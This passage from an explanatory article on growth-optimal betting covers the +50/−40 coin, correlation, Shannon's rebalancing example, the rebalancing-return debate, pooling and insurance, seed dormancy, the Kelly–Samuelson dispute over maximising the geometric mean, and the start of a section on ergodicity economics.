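|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.3 percent | 0.005 |
| 2 | −0.2 percent | 0.82 |
| 3 | +1.6 percent | 4.8 |
| 4 | +2.4 percent | 11 |
| 10 | +3.9 percent | 51 |
| Unlimited | +4.9 percent | 131 |

The expected value after 100 rounds is 131 times the stake, however many coins the player uses. Extra coins only bring typical wealth closer to that value. The average return of N independent coins has 1/N the variance of one coin's return, so ten coins have about a tenth of the volatility drag.

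A player with only two coins can still grow their wealth by holding some of it in cash. Staking a quarter of their wealth on each coin gives a growth rate of 1.2 percent, twice the best rate possible with one coin.

### Correlation

These gains depend on the coins landing independently. Correlation here ranges from 0 for independent coins to 1 for coins that always land alike. Suppose a single toss decides every coin in a fraction ρ of rounds, and the coins land independently in the rest. The correlation between any two coins is then ρ, and the growth rate is a weighted average of the one-coin rate and the independent rate.

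| Coins | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 percent | −1.5 percent | −2.7 percent | −5.3 percent |
| 3 | +1.6 percent | −0.1 percent | −1.8 percent | −5.3 percent |
| 10 | +3.9 percent | +1.6 percent | −0.7 percent | −5.3 percent |
| Unlimited | +4.9 percent | +2.3 percent | −0.2 percent | −5.3 percent |

At a correlation of 0.25, three coins no longer make money. At 0.5, no number of coins is enough. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, give the general formula. If each holding has variance σ², an equal mix of N holdings has variance:

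σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

As N grows, this variance falls towards ρσ² but not below it. An unlimited number of holdings with correlation ρ is therefore only about as good as 1/ρ independent ones, which is why the last row shows −0.2 percent at a correlation of 0.5, the same as for two independent coins.

### Shannon's example

Cash can replace the second coin. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, lectured at MIT on an asset with no long-run growth. In the usual version of the example, its price doubles or halves each round with equal probability. One doubling and one halving cancel, so the growth rate is zero. An investor who rebalances each round to keep half their wealth in the asset and half in cash has a growth factor of 1.5 when the price doubles and 0.75 when it halves. The geometric mean return is √(1.5 × 0.75) − 1, or 6.1 percent a round.

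Rickard's *Shannon's Demon* gives the example of an investor who starts with 200 in stock and 200 in cash. The stock price halves, leaving a total of 300, and the investor moves 50 from cash into stock to have 150 in each. The price then doubles, bringing the total to 450. Without that trade, the investor would have ended with the original 400.

The asset's arithmetic mean return is 25 percent, so staking only part of one's wealth on it produces growth, as with the +50/−40 coin. The Kelly stake for this asset is half of one's wealth.

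According to *Inside Information*, a chapter of a Shannon biography, the first question from the audience was whether Shannon invested this way. "Nah, the commissions would kill you," he replied. The arithmetic supports this for realistic price changes. If a stock with no growth moves 1 percent a day, returning to half stock and half cash each day means trading about 0.25 percent of one's wealth to gain about 0.00125 percent of it. A commission of 0.5 percent of the amount traded would cancel the gain. Trading less often would save most of the commission, but even with no costs the gain is only about 0.3 percent a year.

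### Does rebalancing itself create a return?

Rebalancing means resetting a portfolio to fixed proportions, and writers on investment disagree about why it helps. Willenbrock (2011), in *Diversification Return, Portfolio Rebalancing, and the Commodity Return Puzzle*, argues that the extra return comes from the trades, because the investor sells what has risen and buys what has fallen. In one example, an asset gains 25 percent and then loses 20 percent, while another does the reverse. Both end where they began, but an investor who starts with equal amounts of each and rebalances after the first period gains 5.06 percent.

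Willenbrock also looks at a portfolio split equally between the S&P 500 and long-term US Treasury bonds from 2000 to 2009. The shares returned −0.95 percent a year and the bonds 7.59 percent, which average 3.32 percent. With yearly rebalancing, the portfolio returned 4.44 percent. Willenbrock attributes the 1.12-point difference to rebalancing.

But an investor who never rebalanced would have earned 4.09 percent a year, more than the 3.32 percent average. Each dollar in shares became $0.91 and each dollar in bonds $2.08. Rebalancing added 0.35 percentage points to the untouched portfolio's return. Willenbrock recognizes that an untouched portfolio can beat the average, but attributes this to the growing share of the better asset, which also changes the portfolio's risk.

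A similar problem affects the theorem in *Universal portfolios in continuous time* (2025) that a constantly rebalanced portfolio always does at least as well as the weighted geometric mean of its assets' performance. A portfolio that is never rebalanced also does at least this well, because its final value is the weighted arithmetic mean of the assets' final values, which is never below the geometric mean. Beating this benchmark therefore doesn't show that the rebalancing trades were profitable.

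Cuthbertson, Hayley and colleagues (2016), in *What Does Rebalancing Really Achieve*, argue that rebalancing raises growth only by keeping volatility low. They simulated portfolios of 2 to 100 assets over 100 years, with and without monthly rebalancing. For the same number of assets, the rebalanced portfolios grew faster, but the unrebalanced ones were more volatile because a few successful assets came to dominate them. When they compared portfolios with the same variance, the difference in growth disappeared.

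Two rounds of Shannon's example, starting from 200 in stock and 200 in cash, show what the trades do.

| Price of the asset | Rebalanced | Untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles twice | 900 | 1,000 |
| Doubles, then halves | 450 | 400 |
| Halves, then doubles | 450 | 400 |
| Halves twice | 225 | 250 |
| Expected value | 506.25 | 512.50 |

Rebalancing does better than leaving the portfolio untouched when the price returns to its starting point, and worse when the price keeps rising or keeps falling. On average it slightly lowers final wealth, because it tends to move money out of the asset with the higher expected return. The untouched portfolio grows nearly as fast at first, averaging 5.6 percent a round over these two rounds, compared with 5.9 percent with rebalancing. Its growth rate then falls towards zero as it becomes almost all stock or almost all cash.

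This decline can be slow. For a stock with no growth of its own and volatility of 20 percent a year, a rebalanced half-and-half portfolio grows at 0.50 percent a year, and an untouched one averages 0.48 percent a year over the first ten years. Cuthbertson and colleagues give a formula in which the growth rate falls by σ⁴t/192 after t years. The correct term is σ⁴t/64, because they drop a factor of 3, but their argument still holds. In their simulations of such a portfolio, rebalancing came out ahead less than 70 percent of the time over horizons of up to 100 years, and it took several thousand years before rebalancing was almost certain to win.

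Chambers and Zdanowicz (2014), in *The Limitations of Diversification Return*, reach a similar conclusion for two independent assets that each gain 25 percent or lose 20 percent. Over two periods there are 16 equally likely cases. Rebalancing earns 5.06 cents more per dollar in two of them, 5.06 cents less in two, and the same in the other twelve. Expected wealth is the same either way, but the average compound return is 1.874 percent with rebalancing and 1.867 percent without it, because its extra earnings come in cases where wealth is lower.

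Cuthbertson and colleagues have the better explanation. If assets have independent price changes and equal mean returns, no rebalancing trade is profitable on average. But Willenbrock is right that the long-run growth depends on continuing to trade. If a player bet on three separate +50/−40 coins and never rebalanced, the total would eventually shrink at 5.3 percent a round, like the average of any finite group of players. If the player evened out the stakes after each round, the total would grow at 1.6 percent a round instead.

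The choice of explanation affects what investors do. Cuthbertson and colleagues advise investors to diversify well and rebalance only as much as they need to stay near their chosen proportions. Farago and Hjalmarsson (2022), in *Small Rebalanced Portfolios Often Beat the Market over Long Horizons*, likewise find that untouched portfolios gradually become concentrated in a few stocks. Some advocates instead recommend seeking out volatile assets and trading them often, which would make sense if volatility itself were a source of profit.

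Rebalancing can also add risk. Granger, Greenig and colleagues point out in *Rebalancing Adds Risk* (2014) that a fund that keeps buying shares as they fall loses more in a long decline than one that leaves its holdings alone. They regard the expected return from rebalancing as compensation for this risk. NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, found that rebalanced portfolios had higher returns and lower risk than untouched ones between 1970 and 2011. Chambers and Zdanowicz attribute most such results to prices that tended to reverse. If so, the trades do make money, but only as long as the reversals continue.

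### Pooling results

Players who have only one coin each can get the benefit of several by pooling their wealth. Suppose two players start with 100 each, toss their own coins, and divide the total equally after every round. If one gets heads and the other tails, they have 150 and 60, and each ends the round with 105. The calculation is the same as for one person dividing their wealth between two coins, so each player's growth rate is −0.2 percent. With three players, it is 1.6 percent.

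In continuous time, Peters and Adamou show that members of a group of N have a growth rate of:

μ − σ²/(2N)

Here σ is the volatility of each member's results, and μ is the growth rate of expected wealth, which sharing does not change.

The player who tossed heads gives up 45 by sharing. Judged by expected value, that player should leave, because 150 growing at 5 percent a round always exceeds 105 growing at 5 percent. But a player who leaves and tosses alone has a growth rate of −5.3 percent. After about seven more rounds, that player's typical wealth falls below that of a player who stayed, and it stays below.

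The winner might do better still by leaving to pool with somebody else who has 150, so a pool needs a way to hold its members to the agreement. Peters and Adamou avoid this problem by imagining a mutation that forces organisms to share. Armstrong (2026), in *An ergodic theorem for multi-period mutual insurance*, studies large groups whose contracts must be self-enforcing even if members in the same position band together. Armstrong describes a practical scheme that needs only short-term contracts, and proves that, in the limit of a large group, the scheme treats members in the same position alike. The result requires that no uninsurable shock hits everybody at once, so correlation is again a problem.

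Sharing can also benefit a player with better prospects than the others. According to Peters and Adamou, when two players have the same volatility σ, the better one gains from sharing if their mean returns differ by less than σ²/2. This limit is about 10 percentage points at a volatility of 45 percent, like the coin's, and 2 points at 20 percent. In larger groups of unequal members, *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019) finds that whether sharing helps also depends on who shares with whom.

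### Why both sides can gain from insurance

An insurance premium is usually higher than the expected loss it covers, so buying insurance lowers the buyer's expected wealth by the amount the insurer expects to gain. If both judged the contract by expected value, they would never agree on a price.

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli discussed this problem using the example of a merchant who ships goods by sea. *Insurance makes wealth grow faster* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) gives the example modern figures. The merchant has $100,000 and will make $4,000 if a ship arrives safely. The ship has a 5 percent chance of being lost and would cost $30,000 to replace. An insurer with $1 million charges a premium of $1,800 and offers to pay $34,000 for a loss, which covers the ship and the missed profit. Both sides know the odds, and the insurer is certain to pay if the ship is lost.

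The expected payout is 5 percent of $34,000, or $1,700, so the contract costs the merchant $100 in expected wealth. It nevertheless raises the merchant's growth rate:

- without insurance: 0.95 ln 1.04 + 0.05 ln 0.70 = 1.9 percent a month
- with insurance: ln 1.022 = 2.2 percent a month

The insurer's growth rate also rises, from zero to 0.007 percent a month. Both sides can gain because a $34,000 loss reduces the growth of $100,000 much more than the growth of $1 million.

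The most the merchant should pay is $2,038, the premium at which the two growth rates above are equal. The least the insurer should accept is about $1,728, which leaves its growth rate at zero. Any premium in between benefits both. At $1,700, often called the fair price, the insurer's wealth would shrink in the long run.

A second merchant with $100,000 could not replace the insurer, because taking on the whole risk would require a premium of at least $2,047. But ten such merchants who each took a tenth of the risk could together charge as little as the insurer with $1 million. Peters and Adamou mention a similar arrangement in Rhodes from about 800 BC, in which everyone with a stake in a voyage shared the loss when part of the cargo had to be thrown overboard.

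The range of premiums acceptable to both buyer and seller is wider for more dangerous risks. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (Wand, Kamps and Skjold, 2024) describes a simulation by Peters and Skjold in which agents repeatedly face a 5 percent chance of losing 95 percent of their wealth. The expected loss is 4.75 percent of wealth, but the growth rate without insurance is 0.05 × ln 0.05, or −15 percent each time. Insurance therefore improves an agent's growth rate at any premium below 1 − 0.05^0.05, or 13.9 percent of their wealth. The lowest premium a seller should accept depends on the seller's wealth.

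| Seller's wealth, relative to the buyer's | Lowest premium the seller should accept | Highest premium the buyer should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 times | 13.9 percent | 13.9 percent |
| Equal | 10.4 percent | 13.9 percent |
| 2 times | 6.3 percent | 13.9 percent |
| 10 times | 5.0 percent | 13.9 percent |

In the simulation, agents who buy and sell insurance by this rule end up far richer than agents who judge by expected wealth and so never buy it. The richest agent insures the others, but the table shows that none of them can profitably insure it once they all have less than 86 percent of its wealth. Its wealth then grows more slowly until others catch up.

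By the same reasoning, a player who had to stake everything on the +50/−40 coin should pay up to 5.1 percent of their wealth to be rid of it. Someone ten times as rich should pay the player up to 4.0 percent of the player's wealth to take it over, because for them it is a small bet with a positive expected value.

Wand and colleagues extended the simulation to 4,096 agents on a grid, each of whom could trade only with four neighbours. The gamble was an even chance of gaining 140 percent or losing 60 percent. All the agents gained from insurance, but rich and poor neighbourhoods formed, and the richest tended to stay rich for a long time.

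Logarithmic utility gives exactly the same premiums as the growth rate, so examples like these cannot show which of the two explains why people buy insurance. (A later section covers that dispute.)

### Seeds that wait

Desert plants cannot reduce their risk from drought by producing more seedlings in the same year, because a drought kills all the seedlings at once. Many annual species instead spread the risk over time by leaving some of their seeds dormant in the soil. Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means accepting lower average reproductive success in return for less variation from year to year.

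In 1966 Dan Cohen modelled what fraction of a plant's seeds should germinate each year. For example, suppose that wet and dry years are equally likely, that a germinating seed leaves three seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and that dormant seeds always survive. If every seed germinates, the expected number of seeds grows by 50 percent a year, but the first dry year wipes out the line. If a quarter germinate, the number of seeds is multiplied by 1.5 in a wet year and 0.75 in a dry one. These are the same factors as in Shannon's example, so the line again grows at 6.1 percent a year. A quarter is the best fraction, and Kelly's formula gives the same fraction for a bet that pays 2 to 1 and wins half the time. If a tenth of the dormant seeds died each year, the best fraction would rise to 29 percent.

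*Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* reports that field research has clearly shown that delayed germination spreads these plants' risk over several years. A plant can also spread germination within a season, in case the rains come late. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* shows in a model that dormancy can substitute for this. When more seeds stay dormant, the best strategy is for more of the others to germinate early.

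Geometric mean fitness, the biological counterpart of the geometric mean growth factor, does not always predict which strategy will win. A small population can die out before its long-run growth rate matters. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* discusses a finding by Weissman and colleagues that, when two strategies differ in geometric mean fitness by about 0.01, the one more likely to take over the population switches at a population size of around a hundred. The paper's own models confirm that the outcome also depends on how much the growth rate varies from year to year.

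## Is it rational to maximise the growth rate?

Maximising the growth rate is rational for someone who values each doubling of wealth equally. For people who value money differently, it is usually the wrong rule, however long they plan to keep betting. The economist Paul Samuelson defended this conclusion for about four decades against supporters of the Kelly stake, who now accept most of his mathematics but still disagree about how much it matters.

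The dispute involves expected utility. Utility is how much an outcome is worth to the person deciding, and expected utility is its expected value. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value of an extra coin is inversely proportional to the wealth of the person receiving it. This makes utility the logarithm of wealth, so going from 100 coins to 200 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

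Someone with wealth W who stakes a fraction f of it on the +50/−40 coin has an expected logarithmic utility after one toss of:

ln W + ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

The first term doesn't depend on the stake, and the other two add up to the growth rate, so expected utility and the growth rate both peak at a stake of 25 percent. After n tosses, the expected utility is ln W plus n times the growth rate, so the best stake is still 25 percent.

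Bernoulli's reason for using the logarithm had nothing to do with growth over time. As Peters points out in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Bernoulli also accepted Gabriel Cramer's proposal to use the square root of wealth. Someone with square-root utility would stake 50 percent on the coin, and at that stake wealth does not grow in the long run.

### The argument for growth

Many people have found the following argument convincing:

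1. Everyone prefers more wealth to less.
2. Over a long enough series of bets, someone who maximises growth will almost surely end up ahead of anyone using an essentially different strategy.
3. Therefore everyone with a long horizon should maximise growth.

Both premises are true. Breiman's theorems, described earlier, prove the claim about ending up ahead. (A strategy is "essentially different" if its shortfall in expected growth keeps adding up.) But the conclusion also assumes that a strategy is better whenever it is very likely to end up ahead.

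That assumption is false even for a single choice. Suppose one option pays 101 with probability 99 percent and nothing otherwise, and another pays 100 for certain. The first option is very likely to pay more, but it has a slightly lower expected value and could pay nothing.

Choosing whichever option will probably pay more can also produce circular preferences. The table shows three gambles whose payoffs depend on the same roll of a three-sided die.

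| Roll | Gamble A | Gamble B | Gamble C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Three gambles, A, B and C, each have an equal chance of paying 1, 2 or 3. Their outcomes can be linked so that A pays more than B two times in three, B pays more than C two times in three, and C pays more than A two times in three. Someone who cares only about the money still has no reason to prefer one of them, because all three offer the same chances of the same payoffs. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson argued that the probability of gaining is not enough to judge a bet by, because the utility of each outcome matters too.

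### Samuelson's reply

Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, grants that someone who maximises the growth rate is "virtually certain" to end a long sequence with more wealth, but denies that this makes the strategy optimal, or even approximately optimal, for everyone.

In his example, which Fight Finance's *Geometric and Arithmetic Averages* sets out for students, an investor must put everything into one of three investments. The high-risk one turns each unit into 2.70 or 0.30 with equal probability, the low-risk one turns it into 1.44 or 0.81, and cash stays at 1. The high-risk investment has the highest expected growth factor, 1.5, but its geometric mean is 0.9. The low-risk investment has an expected growth factor of 1.125 and the highest geometric mean, 1.08, so a growth-maximiser chooses it.

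Suppose one toss per round decides both investments. After 100 rounds, the high-risk investor is ahead of the low-risk investor only if there were at least 62 heads, which happens about 1 percent of the time. The typical result is 0.00003 with high risk and 2,200 with low risk, but the expected value is about 4 × 10¹⁷ with high risk and only 130,000 with low risk. For someone who values every extra unit equally, the rare enormous gains outweigh the likely losses. Most of that expected value comes from runs with around 90 heads, and a run with at least 90 occurs about once in 65 quadrillion attempts.

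The disagreement also arises with less extreme valuations. For four kinds of investor, the table gives the certainty equivalent of one round, which is the sure amount that the investor would consider just as good as the gamble.

| Utility of wealth W | 2.70 or 0.30 | 1.44 or 0.81 | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (linear) | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1 |
| √W | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1 |
| ln W | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1 |
| −1/W | 0.54 | 1.04 | 1 |

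An investor with square-root utility also chooses high risk. Each certainty equivalent over n independent rounds is the one-round value raised to the power n, so the order of preference in each row is the same for any number of rounds.

### Why the horizon doesn't matter

All four of these valuations belong to one family, called power utility:

u(W) = W^γ/γ

Setting γ to 1 gives linear utility, ½ gives the square root (times a constant, which makes no difference) and −1 gives −1/W. The logarithm is the limiting case as γ approaches zero. Lower values of γ mean more caution.

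If X is the growth factor in one round, the average of W^γ after n independent rounds is:

(starting wealth)^γ × (average of X^γ)ⁿ

The stake that gives the highest expected utility for one round therefore gives the highest for any number of rounds. Changing the stake along the way does not help. In the last round, the player's wealth only multiplies the expected utility by a constant, so the best stake does not depend on wealth. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Samuelson and Jan Mossin published this result in the late 1960s.

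For the +50/−40 coin, someone with utility −1/W wants to make the average of 1/W as small as possible:

1. The quantity to minimise is ½ × 1/(1 + 0.5f) + ½ × 1/(1 − 0.4f).
2. Its slope is zero when 0.5/(1 + 0.5f)² = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f)².
3. Taking square roots gives (1 − 0.4f)/(1 + 0.5f) = √0.8, or 0.894.
4. Solving for f gives 12.5 percent, about half the Kelly stake.

The table shows the certainty equivalent of 100 tosses at four stakes, starting from 1 and without borrowing.

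| Stake | Linear | √W | ln W | −1/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 percent | 1.86 | 1.72 | 1.59 | **1.36** |
| 25 percent | 3.46 | 2.54 | **1.86** | 1.00 |
| 50 percent | 11.8 | **3.46** | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 100 percent | **131** | 0.94 | 0.005 | 0.0000002 |

The best stake in each column is in bold, and it is the same for any number of tosses. Someone with linear utility stakes everything on every toss, even though a player who stakes 25 percent each time finishes ahead of them in 96 percent of 100-toss runs.

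The most cautious player in the table, whose utility is −1/W, gains nothing from the Kelly stake. A 25 percent stake multiplies wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, and the average of 1/1.125 and 1/0.9 is exactly 1, so this player finds the Kelly stake exactly as good as not playing. After 10,000 tosses, the Kelly bettor has a 99.7 percent chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 12.5 percent. But to the cautious player, 10,000 tosses at the Kelly stake are worth just the starting wealth of 1, while the same tosses at 12.5 percent are worth about 3 × 10¹³. The Kelly stake is worth so much less to this player because in extremely unlucky runs it loses almost everything.

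In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson made the same point with three investors named Tom, Dick and Harriet, whose utilities are √W, ln W and −1/W. They can divide their wealth between cash and a stock that either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its value. Tom puts everything into the stock, Dick half and Harriet two-ninths.

If Dick persuades Harriet to copy him, her certainty equivalent falls from 1.11 to 1.00 per unit of wealth. That is as bad for her as throwing away 10 percent of her money and investing the rest in her own way. Tom also loses the equivalent of 10 percent by copying Dick. Samuelson concluded that these losses do not fade when the game is repeated. After ten rounds, each of them has lost the equivalent of 65 percent of their starting wealth. Even so, if all three invest in their own ways, the probability that Dick ends up richer than both Tom and Harriet approaches 1 as the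 number of rounds grows.

Samuelson conceded this last point in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011), an essay first published in 1979 and written almost entirely in words of one syllable. He says at the start that someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will beat him "with odds that go to one", but winning that contest was not his aim.

The best stake can depend on the horizon if the assumptions change. Samuelson described several such cases in *The Backward Art of Investing Money* (Institutional Investor). Young people with good earning prospects can hold more shares because their future wages are part of their wealth, and they may be able to make up losses by working harder. People who become more willing to take risks as they get richer should allow for the wealth they expect to have. If returns tend to reverse over time, investors more cautious than Bernoulli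 should hold more shares than they otherwise would, and bolder investors should hold fewer. None of these exceptions makes the geometric mean the right target for everyone.

### Merton and Samuelson on exchanging limits

The mistake in the argument for growth is to confuse what happens to wealth in the limit with what happens to expected utility. In the earlier double-or-nothing bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, a player who keeps staking everything almost surely ends with nothing, so the expected value of the limit is zero, but the expected value after n rounds is 1.2ⁿ times the starting stake. Taking the limit before the expectation therefore gives a different answer from taking it afterwards, and only the expectation after n rounds describes a game that ends.

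The time at which the Kelly bettor takes the lead for good differs from run to run and has no upper limit, so there is no number of rounds after which the Kelly bettor is certain to be ahead. If there were, everyone who prefers more money would have to choose the Kelly stake for games of that length.

Merton and Samuelson (1972, published in a journal in 1974), in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, exposed a subtler version of the mistake, which is to assume that an investor with a long horizon needs to know only the mean and variance of the log returns. Some writers inferred this from the central limit theorem, because the logarithm of wealth is a sum of many independent terms and its distribution, suitably scaled, approaches a normal curve. According to Merton and Samuelson, expected utilities calculated from this approximation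 differ systematically from the true ones.

The normal curve is accurate for typical results but not for rare ones, and over many rounds expected utility can depend mostly on the rare ones. For a player who stakes everything on every toss of the +50/−40 coin, the approximation gives an expected wealth after 100 tosses of 186 times the initial stake, while the true figure is 131 times. After 1,000 tosses, the approximation gives 32 times the true figure.

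The approximation can also lead to a disastrous stake. On the 60/40 coin at even money, someone with square-root utility should stake 38 percent. As the stake approaches 100 percent, the mean log return falls without limit, but the variance rises faster, and the approximation counts that variance as a chance of huge gains. The approximate value of the bet therefore rises without limit, even though a single loss would leave the player with almost nothing.

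The approximation does work if a fixed period is divided into more and more independent steps, so that wealth moves almost continuously. The best stake under power utility is then the Kelly stake divided by 1 − γ, which is half Kelly for −1/W and double Kelly for √W. The coin's stakes of 12.5 and 50 percent are close to what this rule gives, even though each toss is a large step.

### What the defenders concede

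Ziemba set out to answer Samuelson but agrees with him on the main mathematical points. The Kelly stake maximises expected utility only for logarithmic utility, and Thorp himself, with Robert Whitley, proved in 1972 that different risk-averse utilities lead to different decisions. Ziemba also accepts that no horizon is long enough to guarantee a good result, and illustrates this with the simulation described earlier, in which one bettor lost 98 percent of their money over 700 favourable bets.

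Ziemba defends the Kelly stake mainly on practical grounds. The Renaissance Medallion hedge fund made thousands of trades that lasted a few seconds each, and for such an investor the stake's long-run properties can matter within months. They are irrelevant to someone buying lottery tickets. Ziemba and two colleagues found that betting on unpopular lottery numbers could give an edge of 82.7 percent, but the Kelly stake for someone with $10 million was only 65 one-dollar tickets, and a large gain would probably take millions of years.

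Ziemba also lists famous investors, including Warren Buffett and George Soros, whose concentrated holdings resemble those of a Kelly bettor. This is weak evidence for the rule, because they may have concentrated their holdings for other reasons, and a list of successful investors leaves out people who made equally large bets and lost.

Harry Markowitz, who founded modern portfolio theory, defended the claim that the growth-maximising portfolio "does better" in the long run, on the grounds that its owner is almost sure to take the lead eventually and keep it. But he added that it doesn't follow that an investor with a finite life and money to spend soon should choose that portfolio. *Some random thoughts on growth optimal* (2021), a blog post about retirement, similarly argues that growth is a sensible target only for money that a retiree can leave alone for years while living on other income.

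Markowitz also proposed a different goal, in which investors care about the growth rate they achieve and not about their final wealth. Over a long game, the achieved rate settles near its expected level, so the Kelly stake becomes the best choice for anyone who prefers faster growth.

Samuelson called a version of this goal, maximising the expected average compound return, arbitrary. The average growth factor over n rounds is the nth root of the total growth factor, so maximising its expected value is the same as maximising expected power utility with γ = 1/n. This makes the value of money depend on the length of the game. On the +50/−40 coin, someone with this goal would stake everything in a game of one toss, 50 percent in a game of two, 28 percent in a game of ten and just over 25 percent in a game of a hundred. People may care about growth rates themselves, as fund managers probably do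 when clients judge them by annual returns. But someone saving for retirement will spend the final sum, and has no obvious reason to value it differently because it took more rounds to earn.

In *A preference foundation for log mean–variance criteria in portfolio choice problems* (2011, first published in 1993), Luenberger looked for preferences that would justify the growth criterion exactly. He considered people who rank infinite sequences of wealth and are indifferent to changes in any finite number of rounds. Ziemba explains that the simplest preferences of this kind lead to maximising the expected logarithm, and more complex ones lead to a trade-off between the mean and variance of the logarithm. This answers Samuelson's complaint that the long-run criterion had no basis in preferences. However, a person with these preferences would not mind being poor for the first million rounds, so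 they seem a poor guide for anyone with a finite life.

### Where preference decides

Mathematics can show which stake suits a given way of valuing money, but not how someone should value it. *Kelly is just about logarithmic utility*, a LessWrong post, concludes that people who find the Kelly stake appealing must have roughly logarithmic utility. Repeating a bet is not a reason to stop maximising expected money. Someone who would stake everything on one bet to maximise expected money should do the same on each of a hundred. If they reject that plan for a hundred bets, they didn't want to maximise expected money on the first one.

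*Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, the post it answers, lists properties that the Kelly stake has whatever the bettor's utility, such as reaching a distant target fastest. Each property is a reason to use the stake only for someone who wants what it provides. A person whose sole aim is to reach a very distant target quickly should bet close to the Kelly stake, even if they don't value each doubling of wealth equally. Another listed property is that a rival's wealth, divided by the Kelly bettor's, has an expected value of at most 1. For someone who stakes everything on each toss of the +50/−40 coin, that expected ratio is exactly 1 after any number of tosses. Yet their expected wealth after 100 tosses is 38 times the Kelly bettor's, and expected wealth is what matters to someone with linear utility.

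A more promising defence, raised in the comments on the LessWrong post, compares strategies at each level of luck. After enough rounds, the Kelly bettor does better than a given rival at the median, the 99th percentile, or any other fixed percentile. But the number of rounds required depends on the percentile, and no number is enough for all of them. After 100 tosses of the +50/−40 coin, a player who stakes everything is ahead of the Kelly bettor if there are 59 or more heads, which happens in 4.4 percent of runs. After 1,000 tosses, the player is ahead in fewer than one run in 20 million. Whether the Kelly stake is better then depends on whether such rare cases should determine the choice, and expected utility theory has no rule for ignoring small probabilities.

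Rare cases matter less if utility has both an upper and a lower limit. With the coin, any fixed stake above zero and below 50 percent makes wealth grow without limit almost surely, so expected utility approaches its upper limit. The Kelly stake is then nearly optimal in a long enough game, but so is a stake of 10 or 40 percent. Samuelson discussed this case in 1971 and found that the optimal bettor usually takes more risk than the Kelly bettor when poor and less when rich.

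*The maximum geometric mean criterion* (Levy, 2025) revisits the debate by excluding preferences that Levy considers economically irrelevant. One investment dominates another if it does at least as well at every level of luck, so everyone who prefers more money should choose it. Levy uses a looser test that allows small exceptions. For portfolios of stocks and bonds held for 12 to 15 years or longer, the growth-maximising portfolio passes this test against the portfolios that more cautious power-utility investors would choose. Less cautious investors (those with 1 − γ below 1.7) would choose the growth-maximising portfolio anyway.

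Levy concludes that Markowitz is right in practice, although neither side's claim about an infinite horizon holds under the test. But an investor with utility −1/W still prefers a different portfolio. The growth-maximising portfolio can rank first only because the test excludes that investor's preferences at long horizons. Levy's conclusion will not persuade someone who thinks it reasonable to be that afraid of a small chance of poverty.

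There is a stronger case for treating the Kelly stake as an upper limit than for betting exactly that amount. Markowitz advised cautious investors never to exceed it, because a larger stake brings wider swings without faster long-run growth. Ziemba goes further and says that Tom, who has square-root utility, simply bets too much. That is a judgement about Tom's preferences, since Tom maximises his own expected utility. But anyone bolder than Dick would accept an even chance of doubling or halving everything they own, which most people would probably refuse. Samuelson thought that Harriet's utility, which leads to about half Kelly, fitted stock market data well.

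Investors may stake far less still, for reasons unrelated to utility. Ziemba reports an example from Thorp in which the investor Mohnish Pabrai considered a deal with an 80 percent chance of at least doubling his money, a 19 percent chance of breaking even and a 1 percent chance of losing it all. If the gain is exactly a doubling, the Kelly stake is 97.5 percent of wealth, and even someone with utility −1/W should stake 80 percent. Pabrai invested 10 percent. Ziemba suggests that Pabrai had other opportunities and reason to doubt the probabilities, which would justify a smaller stake.

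## Do time averages make expected utility theory unnecessary?

Time averages do not make expected utility theory unnecessary. They identify the growth rate that one person's wealth approaches when a gamble is repeated many times, but they don't establish that everyone should maximise that rate. The physicist Ole Peters and several colleagues disagree. Their research programme, ergodicity economics, replaces utility with the growth of wealth over time and treats most apparent differences in people's taste for risk as responses to their circumstances.

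### Two ways to average

An ensemble average combines many parallel runs at one moment, while a time average follows a single run over a long time. With infinitely many runs, the ensemble average is the expected value. A quantity is ergodic if its expected value stays constant and its time average converges to that value with probability 1. The idea comes from nineteenth-century physics. In a gas at equilibrium, the average speed of all the molecules at one instant equals the average speed of one molecule over a long period.

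Wealth is not ergodic in either version of the +50/−40 coin toss, because its expected value keeps rising. Peters and Gell-Mann therefore look at changes in wealth. In the additive version, which pays 50 or costs 40, the expected change is 5 per toss, and the average change per toss over one long run also approaches 5.

In the multiplicative version, the expected change in wealth starts at 5 for a player with 100 and grows to 626 by the hundredth toss. But in a single run, wealth almost surely shrinks towards zero. The player can lose no more than the original 100, so the average change per toss also tends to zero. By contrast, the change in the logarithm of wealth has an expected value of −0.053 on every toss, and its average along a single run converges to the same number.

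| Quantity per toss, starting from 100 | Expected value | Average over one long run | Ergodic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth, additive coin | +5 | +5 | Yes |
| Change in wealth, multiplicative coin | +5, then rising by 5 percent a toss | 0 | No |
| Change in log wealth, multiplicative coin | −0.053 | −0.053 | Yes |
| Percentage return, multiplicative coin | +5 percent | +5 percent | Yes |

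Percentage returns are ergodic, just as log returns are, so ergodicity alone doesn't determine what a player should maximise. A player's average percentage return settles at +5 percent even as their money shrinks towards zero. The case for the logarithm also depends on log returns adding up over time, which percentage returns don't do.

### One life instead of many

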